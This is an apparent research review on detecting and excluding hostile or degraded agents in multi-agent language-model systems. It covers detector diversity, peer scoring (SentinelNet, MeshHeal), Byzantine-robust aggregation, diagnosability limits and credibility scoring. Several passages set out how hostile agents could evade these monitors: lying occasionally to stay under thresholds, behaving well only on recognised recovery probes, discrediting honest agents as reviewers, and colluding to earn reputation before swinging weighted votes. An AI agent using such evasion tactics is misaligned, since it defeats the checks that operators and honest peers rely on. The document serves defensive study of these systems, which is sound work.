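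On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled a feature file at Cloudflare with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software could handle at most 200 features, and the faulty file had more. Machines across the network loaded it and failed. Websites that used Cloudflare showed error pages, and most core traffic didn't recover for about three hours, even though no attacker was involved.

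Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, so two different programs received the faulty file. The new one returned errors. The old one kept traffic moving but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. Running two programs didn't prevent the failure because both depended on the same file.

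The fault was also hard to diagnose because at first only part of the database produced bad files. The network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions went out, and the engineers suspected an attack. Once they had found the cause, they stopped sending out the bad file, sent an earlier version through the same central distribution system, and restarted the software.

SentinelNet's detectors would face a similar risk if one developer sent a new scorer to every agent. The developer could update one agent first and watch for trouble before updating the rest, but this would leave most of the detectors out of date for longer. Cloudflare sends out its file quickly because attackers keep changing their tactics. Its remedies include checking internal files as strictly as files from customers, and adding more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. Such a switch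 would have limited this outage, but it is a central control that an attacker could misuse.

### The price of using different models

The natural remedy for shared blind spots is to build the detectors on different models. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the detectors are as well as how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both make an error as

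*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

Suppose an agent runs two similar detectors and discards any message that either one flags. If each misses 10 percent of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same attack with probability 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. If a detector from another model family replaces the second one, lowering the correlation to 0.3 but missing 20 percent of attacks, that probability is 0.02 + 0.036, or 5.6 percent, so the more diverse pair stops no more attacks.

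Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with real models. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9 versus 9.8 percent). With a second kind, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35 versus 0.42), but the share was higher (8.9 versus 8.4 percent).

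One reason is that two families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, using different families reduced shared errors by about one percentage point with the first classifier and not at all with the second. Accuracy mattered more than family. Reading verdicts from the models' activations instead of their direct answers cut shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, although the remaining errors were no less correlated.

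Weaker detectors do more damage in the original group, where each agent relies on its own detector. Suppose the group replaces five identical detectors, which each miss 10 percent of attacks, with five independent ones. Two of the new detectors also miss 10 percent, but the other three, the best the group can find, miss 20 percent. The table compares the two groups.

| Outcome | Five identical detectors | Five independent detectors, three of them weaker |
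|---|---|---|
| Tie, if hostile votes count | 0% | 40.3% |
| C wins, if hostile votes count | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| C wins without hostile votes | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Diversity among detectors therefore helps if the aggregator can discard hostile votes, and is harmful otherwise. Using equally good detectors would avoid this trade-off. Chen found that a diverse group of models beat a less diverse one when the models were of similar quality. However, a developer may not find five detectors that are both different and equally good.

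Building several detectors also costs more than building one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* independent versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one, though language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Some versions will be unusable. Ron and colleagues rejected 21 of their 69 attempts because the program was missing, crashed or gave wrong answers in the acceptance tests. Each detector also adds maintenance costs, because someone has to test and update it as attacks change.

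Detectors built on different base models may still fail together if developers train them all on the same staged debates, because every detector will have seen the same few attacks. Training on separate samples of one dataset is unlikely to fix this. Gorbett and colleagues tried it with the classifiers for their pairs of models. The correlation fell by 0.043 with one kind of classifier and didn't fall with the other, and the rate of shared errors didn't change with either. Staging different attacks for each detector would be a stronger test of whether varied training helps.

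Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a statement and its opposite, for example that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in their direct answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks the same as two correct answers.

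Giving the detectors different evidence may make their failures more independent than giving them different models would. In the lorry example, five very different models could all accept the message "The bridge is open" unless one of them had its own road report.

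## Honest agents wrongly excluded, and how they return

Suppose one agent in the lorry example has its own road report showing that the bridge is closed, while all the others have accepted a false message that it is open. A detector that shares the majority's belief will give the informed agent's answer a low score, and the group may exclude the only member that could have corrected the mistake.

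A sender may get a low score because it is hostile, made a mistake, read a false document, believed a hostile agent's argument, or knows something the receiver doesn't. SentinelNet's scorer can't tell these cases apart because it was trained only on whether answers were right.

False documents can do a lot of damage even when no agent means to deceive. Becker and colleagues found that one relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. When the agents voted, a one-sentence warning that the material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points, and the warning did no significant harm when the material was true. A group can therefore undo some of the damage without excluding anyone.

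### Honest data that looks like an attack

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies the same difficulty in federated learning. Each machine, or worker, computes changes to a shared model from its own data, and a server combines these changes. To limit the influence of hostile workers, the server may use a rule such as the median instead of the average.

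These rules work well when honest workers send similar proposals, but workers with different data send different ones. Suppose four honest workers send −1 and three send +1. The average is about −0.14, but the median is −1, the same as if the three workers that sent +1 had been left out.

The same thing happened when the team trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. With 20 honest workers that had similar data, every rule in the table reached 97.7 to 98.8 percent accuracy. The first column of figures shows the results when the workers had different data but were still all honest.

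| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, proposals paired | Copying attack | Copying attack, proposals paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Median of each number separately | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Krum, which keeps the proposal closest to most others | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |

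Without attackers, the three protective rules scored 8 to 17 points lower when workers had different data than when they had similar data, mostly because the model never learned the rare digits. In the copying attack, five hostile workers out of 25 sent exact copies of one honest worker's proposals. No filter could recognise these copies as hostile from their content, because an honest worker had produced the originals. But the copies made that worker's data count six times, and all three protective rules then did worse than a plain average.

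Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no rule can remove this problem completely. Suppose nine workers send 0 and one sends 10. If the tenth worker is hostile, the honest average is 0, and if it is honest, the average is 1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its result must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. In general, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to

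δζ²,

where δ is the share of workers that may be hostile and ζ² measures how much the honest workers differ. The product is zero if the honest workers all agree or if none can be hostile.

Pairing the proposals at random and averaging each pair before applying the rule helped in every case where a protective rule had failed. The averages differ from each other less than single proposals do, so the rule discards less data from honest workers. However, one hostile worker can spoil a whole pair. With eight workers, three of them hostile, three of the four pairs could contain a hostile member, which would raise the hostile share from 37.5 to 75 percent. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes this worst case and adds that random grouping isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences between honest workers in every round.

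Language-model agents have an advantage over the server because they exchange reasons as well as results, so a receiver can sometimes open the source or repeat the calculation. The limit still applies to whatever the receiver can't check. It matters less when every honest agent can solve the whole problem, since their answers then tend to agree, and more in a group of specialists, whose work is supposed to look different.

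### When the minority is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter has the right answer. Three models from different companies, none of them hostile, answered 1,754 questions, debated for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 39.1 percent of the questions. The lone agent was right in 25.5 percent of those splits, so a filter that always dropped the minority answer would have discarded a correct one that often. On CommonsenseQA, the lone agent was right in 47.0 percent of splits.

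Always siding with the lone agent would have lowered accuracy by 19.16 points. A GPT-4o judge that read the debates also did some harm, overturning the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times. A small classifier did better, with 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. It was trained on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone agent held its position and whether it brought new arguments, and it raised accuracy by 1.71 points out of a possible 10. Some of that gain may come from choosing a separate cut-off for each set of questions, since the best single cut-off raised accuracy by 1.08 points.

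Features like these would be less useful with an adversary in the group, because a hostile agent also holds its position and invents new arguments. Even among honest agents, persistence is a weak sign that an agent is right. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* reports that agents in a minority are better at keeping a right answer than at giving up a wrong one, so they tend to keep their first answer.

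A group that wants to protect a correct minority has to act early. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by round three every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification ballot corrected errors when it was held before the debate but had no effect when it was held afterward. Recording the agents' first answers before they read each other's would at least preserve the disagreement.

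### Victims that resemble their attacker

An honest agent that believes a hostile one gives the same wrong answer. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a single attacker in a group of ten led 39.3 percent of the honest agents to choose its false answer. That is three or four victims, so a detector that flagged every wrong answer would flag mostly honest agents. Agents also held the false answer privately far more often than they endorsed it in the discussion, and a detector that reads only messages would miss the victims who did not endorse it.

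In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such agents infected, meaning that they are outside the attacker's control and answered correctly at first but wrongly later. They criticise SentinelNet, among others, for often confusing infected agents with the source of the attack. Like G-Safeguard, their system is a central monitor built on a graph network. It estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected, partly from how the agent's messages have changed since the previous round.

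The monitor then replaces an attacker with a copy of a trusted agent, but it keeps an infected agent in the group and has a language model remove the malicious content from its reply. After attacks on GPT-4o mini agents' memory, 6.1 percent of agents gave bad answers in round three with this system, compared with 18.0 percent under G-Safeguard and 38.3 percent without a defence. In the team's tests, removing the remedy did more damage than removing any other part of the system.

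The definition of infection also covers an honest agent that goes from right to wrong through its own mistake. Zhou and colleagues assume that every infection comes from a neighbour. If the monitor finds an infected agent with no suspicious neighbour, it either clears that agent or reclassifies one of the neighbours, so one agent's mistake could cast suspicion on another. Replacing an agent's model, memory and tools also requires an operator with authority over that agent, which a group with several owners doesn't have.

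### Ninety-nine honest agents and nine hostile ones

Even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly honest agents if hostile ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are hostile, and the detector's false positive and false negative rates are both 10 percent. It flags 9 of the 10 hostile agents and 99 of the 990 honest ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged agents, or about 8 percent, are hostile.

This is hard to see in laboratory tests because such a large share of the agents are hostile. In the usual group of five honest agents and three hostile ones, the same detector flags an average of 2.7 hostile agents and 0.5 honest ones, so 84 percent of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct among the 1,000 agents, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.9 percent.

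A second check on the flagged agents helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. It would then leave about 8 hostile agents and 10 honest ones flagged. But if the first detector flagged a specialist because its work looked strange, the second probably will too.

Repeated checks make permanent exclusion costlier. With a 10 percent risk per round and independent errors, SentinelNet's one-strike rule would exclude 27 percent of honest agents over three rounds. Over five rounds, the share rises to

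1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

So a group with five honest agents would lose two on average, and in a long enough collaboration it would lose all five. If the errors aren't independent, the total loss is smaller but less evenly spread. In the extreme case, the detector misjudges the same 10 percent of agents every round, and those agents never take part.

Letting excluded agents return limits the loss of honest ones. If an honest agent has a 10 percent chance of being excluded in each round, and an excluded one has a 50 percent chance of being readmitted, the share of honest agents excluded settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent.

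SentinelNet always drops the *k* lowest-ranked agents, so it excludes honest agents even when no agent in the group is hostile. In a group of eight honest agents, it excludes 12.5 percent in the first round when *k* is 1 and 37.5 percent when *k* is 3.

Feng and Pan report a false positive rate of 8 to 13 percent for SentinelNet in debates without an attacker, but their published procedure couldn't produce a rate below 12.5 percent in a group of eight. They report the same range for debates with three attackers and cite the same chart for both, so it is unclear whether they measured the two separately.

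They also write that an agent must score low in several rounds before it is permanently isolated, but Algorithm 1 blacklists an agent after one low-scoring round. The system they tested may therefore have used a more lenient rule than Algorithm 1. Accuracy stayed high when there was no attacker, so the group could evidently answer those questions without the wrongly excluded agents.

### How MeshHeal compares an agent with its peers

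MeshHeal separates two decisions that SentinelNet makes together. It decides at once whether to use a piece of work, and it waits for more evidence before excluding the agent that produced it. Each piece of work goes through the following review:

1. A neighbour with the same ability and in good standing scores the work from 0 to 1 three times, and the system takes the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores are very far apart, two reviewers form a committee. They score the work separately, exchange explanations and score it again.
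3. If the average of their final scores is 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write a corrected version, which replaces the original.

The disagreement rule in step 2 seldom applies on its own. It requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the highest possible value for three scores between 0 and 1 is about 0.58.

The score then counts towards the agent's record, even if the reviewers replaced the work. For an agent *i*, the shortfall on one piece of work is

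*x*ᵢ = *q̄* − *q*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is its review score and *q̄* is the average of recent scores for neighbours in good standing that did the same type of task with the same ability. Suppose two such neighbours average 0.90 and 0.86, so *q̄* is 0.88. If the agent's work scores 0.08, the shortfall is 0.80. If it scores 0.88, the shortfall is zero.

One bad answer proves little, so MeshHeal averages the last eight shortfalls. It then compares that average, *x̄*ᵢ, with the neighbours' own averages:

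*z*ᵢ = (*x̄*ᵢ − *m*) / max(*m* − *p*₂₅, 0.10).

Here *m* is the median of the neighbours' average shortfalls and *p*₂₅ is their 25th percentile. The denominator measures how much healthy agents normally vary, and is at least 0.10 so that tiny differences don't count as alarming.

An agent can be normal, watched or isolated. It becomes watched when *z* reaches 1.2, and from then on every piece of its work goes to a committee. It becomes isolated when *z* is at least 2.0 on two updates in a row. An isolated agent still passes messages along but gets no ordinary work. The table continues the example with *m* at 0.02 and the minimum of 0.10 as the divisor. Each answer scores either 0.88 or 0.08.

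| Poor answers among the last eight | Average shortfall | *z* | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | Normal |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.8 | Normal |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.8 | Watched |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.8 | Isolated, if *z* is still at least 2.0 at the next update |
| 8 | 0.80 | 7.8 | Isolated, if *z* is still at least 2.0 at the next update |

Comparing each agent's scores with those of peers that have the same ability protects specialists and agents that get hard tasks. If a type of problem is difficult or its reviewers are strict, the peers' scores fall too, so the agent's shortfall against them stays small. But an agent that is the only one with its ability has no peers to compare with, so its state doesn't change. This protects an honest specialist from wrongful isolation, but it also keeps a hostile specialist from being isolated.

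The comparison doesn't protect a correct minority. If the reviewers share a false belief, they will keep giving a low score to the one agent that is right.

MeshHeal tests whether an isolated agent has recovered by occasionally sending it real work, called a recovery probe. The agent becomes eligible for a probe ten tasks after its isolation or its last probe, and gets the next suitable piece of work that reaches a neighbour. A committee reviews the result before anyone uses it. The agent moves up to watched once *z* falls below 2.0, and to normal once a later update leaves *z* below 1.2.

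### How quickly agents left and returned

Chen and colleagues tested MeshHeal on three sets of questions covering reasoning, mathematics and professional knowledge. With two of six agents degraded, it answered 83.9 percent correctly, about the same as the 83.1 percent with all six healthy. SAC fell from 82.2 to 74.6 percent and used about three and a half times as many tokens. Symphony, in which several groups of agents plan in parallel and then vote, came closest to MeshHeal at 80.7 percent, but used more than twice MeshHeal's tokens.

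Over five runs of the mathematics test with recovery, the researchers recorded when each agent left and returned.

| Agent | Tasks until isolation, average and range | Tasks from repair to normal work, average and range |
|---|---|---|
| A5 | 8.0 (2–16) | 46.0 (30–63) |
| A3 | 12.4 (6–22) | 45.0 (42–51) |

Apart from probes, both agents stayed isolated until their strong models came back. Returning took about four times as long as leaving because an isolated agent gets at most one probe every ten tasks, and its old low scores remain in the average for a while. A wrongly isolated agent might return sooner, since it would have fewer low scores to outweigh. Shorter gaps between probes would speed up every return but also send more work to agents that were still broken.

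The slow route back is still better than none, as the poor recovery of AgentNet and RAPS in the same test showed.

Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding which agents to isolate. They used two pairs of models, each with a strong model for healthy agents and a weak one for degraded agents. Each test had four healthy agents and two degraded ones.

| Rule | First pair: healthy agents isolated | First pair: degraded agents missed | Second pair: healthy agents isolated | Second pair: degraded agents missed |
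|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score threshold | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Running total of the agent's own low scores | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Comparison with peers | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

The fixed threshold made no mistakes with one pair of models but isolated every healthy agent with the other. A developer who had tested only the pair where it worked would have had no warning of this failure. Six agents are too few to show that peer comparison never isolates a healthy one, but they do show that a fixed threshold can fail badly when the models change.

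Waiting for repeated failures before excluding an agent matters as much as the comparison. Committees still gave a failing score to 4.4 percent of healthy agents' outputs, some of which were wrong. Assuming failures are independent, a healthy agent would have an 89 percent chance of exclusion within 50 outputs if one failing score meant permanent exclusion. Its chance of three or more failures in any given eight outputs, the threshold for isolation in the earlier example, is about 0.4 percent.

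Replacing work also did little harm when the reviewers were mistaken. Of 32 correct final answers they sent for correction, one became wrong. Of 32 wrong answers, 15 became right.

### An agent that lies one time in eight

All these results concern degraded agents, which still tried to do good work but used a model too weak for it. Reviewers gave the degraded agents' outputs an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.89 for those of healthy agents. A hostile agent with a strong model would be harder to recognise.

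A hostile agent could work honestly most of the time and choose when to lie. In the earlier example, an agent with one poor answer in every eight has a *z* of 0.8 and stays normal indefinitely. The reviewers may catch and replace some of its lies, but each one caught lowers its score only slightly, and a lie they believe doesn't lower it at all. An isolated agent could also recognise a probe, because it gets no other work, and behave well until the group readmitted it.

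A hostile agent can also do damage as a reviewer. In the six-agent network, every agent had only two peers with the same ability, so a hostile peer in good standing would sit on every committee that judged that agent. Suppose the hostile reviewer scores a good answer 0 and the honest one scores it 0.88. The average of 0.44 is just high enough for the group to use the answer. But the shortfall is also 0.44, and if that continues, *z* reaches 4.2 and the honest agent becomes isolated.

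In Chen and colleagues' tests, the degraded agents also reviewed with their weak model, but no reviewer set out to discredit an honest agent. Larger committees that take the median would make such attacks harder but would require more model calls.

### What each response costs when it is wrong

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the group does about it. Suppose the detectors in the usual group of eight miss all three hostile agents and flag agent 5, which is honest and answers B. The table compares four responses, with everything else unchanged.

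| Response to the false alarm | What the group loses | Vote for B and C |
|---|---|---|
| One agent drops the message | One argument for B, for one reader in one round | 5 to 3 |
| The aggregator halves agent 5's weight | Half a vote | 4.5 to 3 |
| One agent excludes agent 5 | All its later arguments, for one reader | 5 to 3 |
| The whole group excludes agent 5 | Its arguments, its vote and any skill or tool that only it has | 4 to 3 |

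After group-wide exclusion, C needs only one convert instead of two to win. Local exclusion doesn't change the vote, but it can still cause harm if every agent runs the same detector, because they may all exclude agent 5 at once.

The gentler responses give less protection when the flagged agent really is hostile. An agent that has one message dropped can send another, and three hostile agents at half weight still have one and a half votes between them.

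Zhou and colleagues directly compared the two responses that Xie and colleagues had proposed, removing suspects and prompting them to return to their role. With GPT-4o mini on CommonsenseQA, where the attack did a lot of damage, the majority was right 41.7 percent of the time without a defence, 46.7 percent with prompting and 51.7 percent with removal. On the mathematics questions of GSM8K, where the attack did less damage, the order reversed. The majority was right 81.7 percent of the time without a defence, 75.0 percent with prompting and 65.0 percent with removal.

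The percentages are consistent with about 60 questions per test, so a five-point gap is only about three questions. Still, the 17-point loss on GSM8K is what one would expect if honest agents that the group needed were often removed.

Checking the claim may work better than any of these penalties. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared defences against false statements spreading through a group. Isolating agents lowered the hallucination rate from 0.118 to 0.104, and checking statements against an outside source lowered it to 0.089. Such a check would also have shown that the agent with the road report was right, if the group had a way to look up the bridge.

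Permanent, group-wide exclusion makes sense for conduct that can't be an honest mistake, such as signing two conflicting messages for the same step of a task. A low score never proves such conduct, so an agent excluded for low scores should have a way to return.

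## Hostile majorities, collusion and false identities

In MeshHeal, one hostile reviewer could get an honest agent isolated by scoring its good work as worthless. Any group whose members judge each other runs this risk, because some may be lying. How much can such a group still learn from its members' verdicts?

### Units that test each other

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) addresses a similar question for computers whose parts check each other for faults. In its model, each unit tests some of the others and reports a pass or a fail. A healthy unit's reports are always right, but a faulty unit may report anything. An observer who knows only that at most *t* units are faulty has to identify every faulty unit from the reports.

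Preparata and colleagues proved that this takes at least 2*t* + 1 units, and that at least *t* others must test each one. For example, suppose up to three units may be faulty and only two units test unit A. If both testers are faulty, no healthy unit has tested A, so the observer can't tell whether A is the third faulty one.

The group of eight agents can therefore tolerate three hostile members, since that requires at least 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 agents. The one-third bound for the Byzantine generals allowed only two. The testing model allows more because honest units never misjudge anyone and a single honest observer receives every report.

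Meeting both conditions isn't always enough. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that they are sufficient when no two units test each other. But suppose there are five agents, A to E, of which up to two are hostile, and B and C test each other. A is the only other agent that tests them. D and E correctly report that A is hostile, while B and C accuse each other. Either B or C must be lying, but A's reports can't be trusted, so the group can't tell which.

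Eight agents can avoid this problem if they are arranged in a circle and each one tests the next three, which takes 24 tests. If the group can replace hostile agents one at a time and test again after each replacement, 12 well-chosen tests are enough to find at least one of them.

### Two accounts of the same accusations

With four agents, two of them hostile, the group is one short of the five it needs. Suppose the agents give these verdicts on each other:

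| Judge | On agent 1 | On agent 2 | On agent 3 | On agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | Honest | Hostile | Hostile |
| Agent 2 | Honest | – | Hostile | Hostile |
| Agent 3 | Hostile | Hostile | – | Honest |
| Agent 4 | Hostile | Hostile | Honest | – |

Agents 1 and 2 may be honest while agents 3 and 4 cover for each other, or agents 3 and 4 may be honest while agents 1 and 2 lie. Both explanations fit all twelve verdicts, so an observer cannot tell from the verdicts which is correct.

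If a fifth, honest agent joins, three agents vouch for each other. An honest agent vouches only for honest agents, so the three are either all honest or all hostile. The observer can conclude that they are honest only if it already knows that hostile agents are in the minority, which means that at most two of the five are hostile.

The limit applies to an outsider who has only the verdicts. Agent 1 knows that it is honest, and the model assumes that its tests are right, so it can reject the second account immediately. This is an advantage of peer detectors, since an honest agent with an accurate detector can ignore any number of hostile peers. The user and the aggregator are still outsiders. If five of the eight agents are hostile, C can win by five to three even when all three honest agents keep B.

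Real detectors also make mistakes. Suppose each honest agent misjudges a peer 10 percent of the time, independently, and the group excludes any member that at least four of the other seven accuse. If all three hostile agents accuse agent 1, a single mistake among its four honest peers will exclude it. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, more than three times the risk from one honest detector. Requiring five accusations lowers the risk to about 5 percent, but a hostile agent then escapes unless all five honest agents accuse it, which happens only 59 percent of the time.

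In large groups, detection depends on how the network is connected as well as on how many agents are hostile. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, showed that an observer can identify almost every member from a few tests per agent, even if honest agents outnumber hostile ones by just one. This requires a network in which every small set of agents has many neighbours outside the set. If removing a few agents would break the network into small pieces, hostile agents in those positions can keep the observer from being certain that any particular member is honest, even if 99 percent of the group is.

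### A system that worked with three hostile agents in five

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, report gains in groups of two honest and three hostile agents, which seems to break the majority limit. Their system gives each agent a credibility score that carries over from one question to the next. For each question, it does the following:

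1. The agents answer and, in most versions, exchange messages.
2. An aggregator combines the answers, giving more weight to agents with higher credibility. It is either a formula or a coordinator model.
3. The group receives a reward *r* between −1 and 1 for the quality of the result.
4. Each agent gets a contribution score *s*ᵢ for its influence on the result, whether good or bad.
5. The system updates each agent's credibility *C*ᵢ.

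The update is

new *C*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ(1 + η*s*ᵢ*r*),

where η sets how fast the scores change. In the experiments η was 0.1, and the contribution scores for each question added up to 1. An agent with a credibility of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.4 drops to 0.48 if the group's answer is wrong (*r* = −1) and rises to 0.52 if it is right (*r* = 1).

Suppose all five agents start with a credibility of 0.5 and a credibility-weighted vote picks the answer. The three hostile agents win at first, so each contributes one-third to every wrong answer and loses 3.3 percent of its credibility each time. After 12 wrong answers, each is down to 0.333. Their combined weight is then just under 1.0, so the two honest agents, still at 0.5 each, outvote them.

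The minority eventually wins because the reward comes from someone who knows that C is wrong. If the agents voted on the reward themselves, the three hostile ones would award the group +1 for every wrong answer, and their credibility would keep rising.

### Who gets the credit

When the agents don't talk to each other, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's reward. Imagine adding the answers one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward when its answer arrives:

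*s*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|!(*N* − |*S*| − 1)!/*N*!] × [*R*(*S* with *i*) − *R*(*S*)].

Here *N* is the number of agents, the sum runs over every set *S* of the other agents, and *R*(*S*) is the reward the group would have earned using only the answers in *S*.

In an example with one honest agent and two hostile ones, the reward is 1 if the right answer wins, −1 if the wrong one wins and 0 for a tie or no answers. The honest agent's Shapley value is then 2/3, and each hostile agent's is −5/6. These values add up to −1, but Ebrahimi and colleagues specify that contributions add up to 1, so the values need to be divided by −1 before the update. When the wrong answer wins, each hostile agent then loses 8.3 percent of its credibility and the honest one gains 6.7 percent. Without the division, a hostile agent's negative contribution times the negative reward would raise its credibility.

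Five agents have 32 possible subsets, and each extra agent doubles the number. If the agents talk, every subset would also need its own conversation, so a judge model reads the messages and assigns the contributions instead.

The worked examples in Ebrahimi and colleagues' paper don't follow the paper's formula. In the example below, the group wrongly answered C, so the reward was −1.

| Agent | Contribution | Credibility before | After, by the formula | After, as reported |
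|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.4841 | 0.4841 | 0.4940 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.3613 | 0.3613 | 0.3686 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.4034 | 0.3873 | 0.3951 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.4561 | 0.4379 | 0.4468 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.5139 | 0.5036 | 0.5139 |

The reported figures fit almost exactly if one first subtracts the average contribution, 0.2, from each agent's contribution. Under that rule, an agent gains credibility from a wrong answer if the judge thinks it had less influence than average. Agent 5 gave the group's wrong answer, C, from beginning to end and lost no credibility.

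### Gains, a loss and the role of the judge

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested three small models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows accuracy with credibility scores and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the same coordinator without them. In one arrangement the agents exchanged messages over randomly chosen links, and in the other they formed a chain ordered by credibility.

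| Model | Task | Random links | Ordered chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 47.5% (+8) | 43.0% (+20) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open research questions | 52.0% (+51) | 84.0% (+20) |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 12.0% (+6) | 13.0% (+11) |
| Mistral 7B | Open research questions | 86.0% (+14) | 77.0% (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 75.5% (+10.5) | 60.0% (+10) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open research questions | 59.0% (+17) | 90.0% (+5) |

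Credibility scores usually helped, but with Mistral agents in a chain, accuracy on the research questions fell from 84 to 77 percent. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't explain the fall, even though their text describes gains of 6 to 30 points for every model and task. The research questions have no single right answer, so the results depend heavily on the judge's opinion. The largest gain should also be treated with caution, because it implies that the coordinator got only 1 percent right without credibility scores.

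On GSM8K, a plain majority vote did better than the credibility system, although most of the voters were hostile. This was possible because the hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer, perhaps persuaded by the honest ones. A hostile majority that kept giving the wrong answer would be a harder test.

The credibility system scored about 31 percent on four-option mathematics and statistics questions, whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were hostile. The score was steady but only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

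The results depended on the judge. With Qwen agents on GSM8K, replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge cut accuracy by 54 percent. Even GPT-4o mini often accepted faulty code, although it had a reference solution and a set of tests. On 50 coding problems, a single agent solved 32 percent before communicating with the others, while the credibility system solved 16 percent with the agents linked in a chain and 12 percent with them linked at random.

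### Evidence from outside the group

These results are consistent with the majority limit, which concerns what an observer can learn from the agents' verdicts alone. In the example with four agents, one question with a known answer could show which pair was lying. Ebrahimi and colleagues' system gets this kind of evidence after every question, from an answer key, a person or a judge model. Ebrahimi and colleagues also state that they trust the coordinator in the version that has one.

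The system therefore has a central judge, which has the weaknesses of any central monitor. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge has to be stronger than the agents, it might be better to have the judge do the task itself.

A little outside help can be enough, though. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies people rating many items, such as students grading each other's essays, when most of the raters may be hostile and working together. Reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so they form one large cluster. If 30 percent of the raters are reliable, at most three separate clusters can be that large. A manager can find the reliable one by personally rating a few items and seeing which cluster agrees with those ratings.

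In Steinhardt and colleagues' procedure, the number of items the manager must check depends on the accuracy required, but doesn't grow with the number of raters. The manager rates these items only after everyone else has finished, so hostile raters can't behave well on just those items. They explain that the manager's ratings are necessary because hostile raters can copy the reliable raters' whole pattern of ratings but apply it to the wrong items. When reliable raters are in the minority, nothing in the data then shows which pattern is the original.

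Honest agents can therefore do without a central monitor only if they are in the majority or can check the facts themselves, as the agent with its own road report could. Otherwise, a person or system that the members trust has to supply the missing evidence from outside the group.

### Praise, accusation and borrowed reputation

A group can't reliably identify colluders by looking for agents that always praise each other, because honest agents do this too, as both pairs did in the example above. Colluders can also accuse each other, and *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) describes near-optimal strategies in which they do. *Corruption Detection on Networks* notes that a corrupt member may report accurately on some neighbours to establish a good record. For example, if everyone already suspects agent 8, its partners lose little by denouncing it, and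 they look more honest afterwards.

Colluders can also behave well until they have enough credibility to win a weighted vote. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three hostile agents with good records against seven honest ones. The three win if each has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent.

MiniRep tries to prevent this by lowering an agent's weight when its current answer looks poor or suspicious, whatever its record. It also caps the combined weight of agents that run the same model, since their agreement isn't independent evidence. On a set of mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 61.95 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 54.37 percent for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions.

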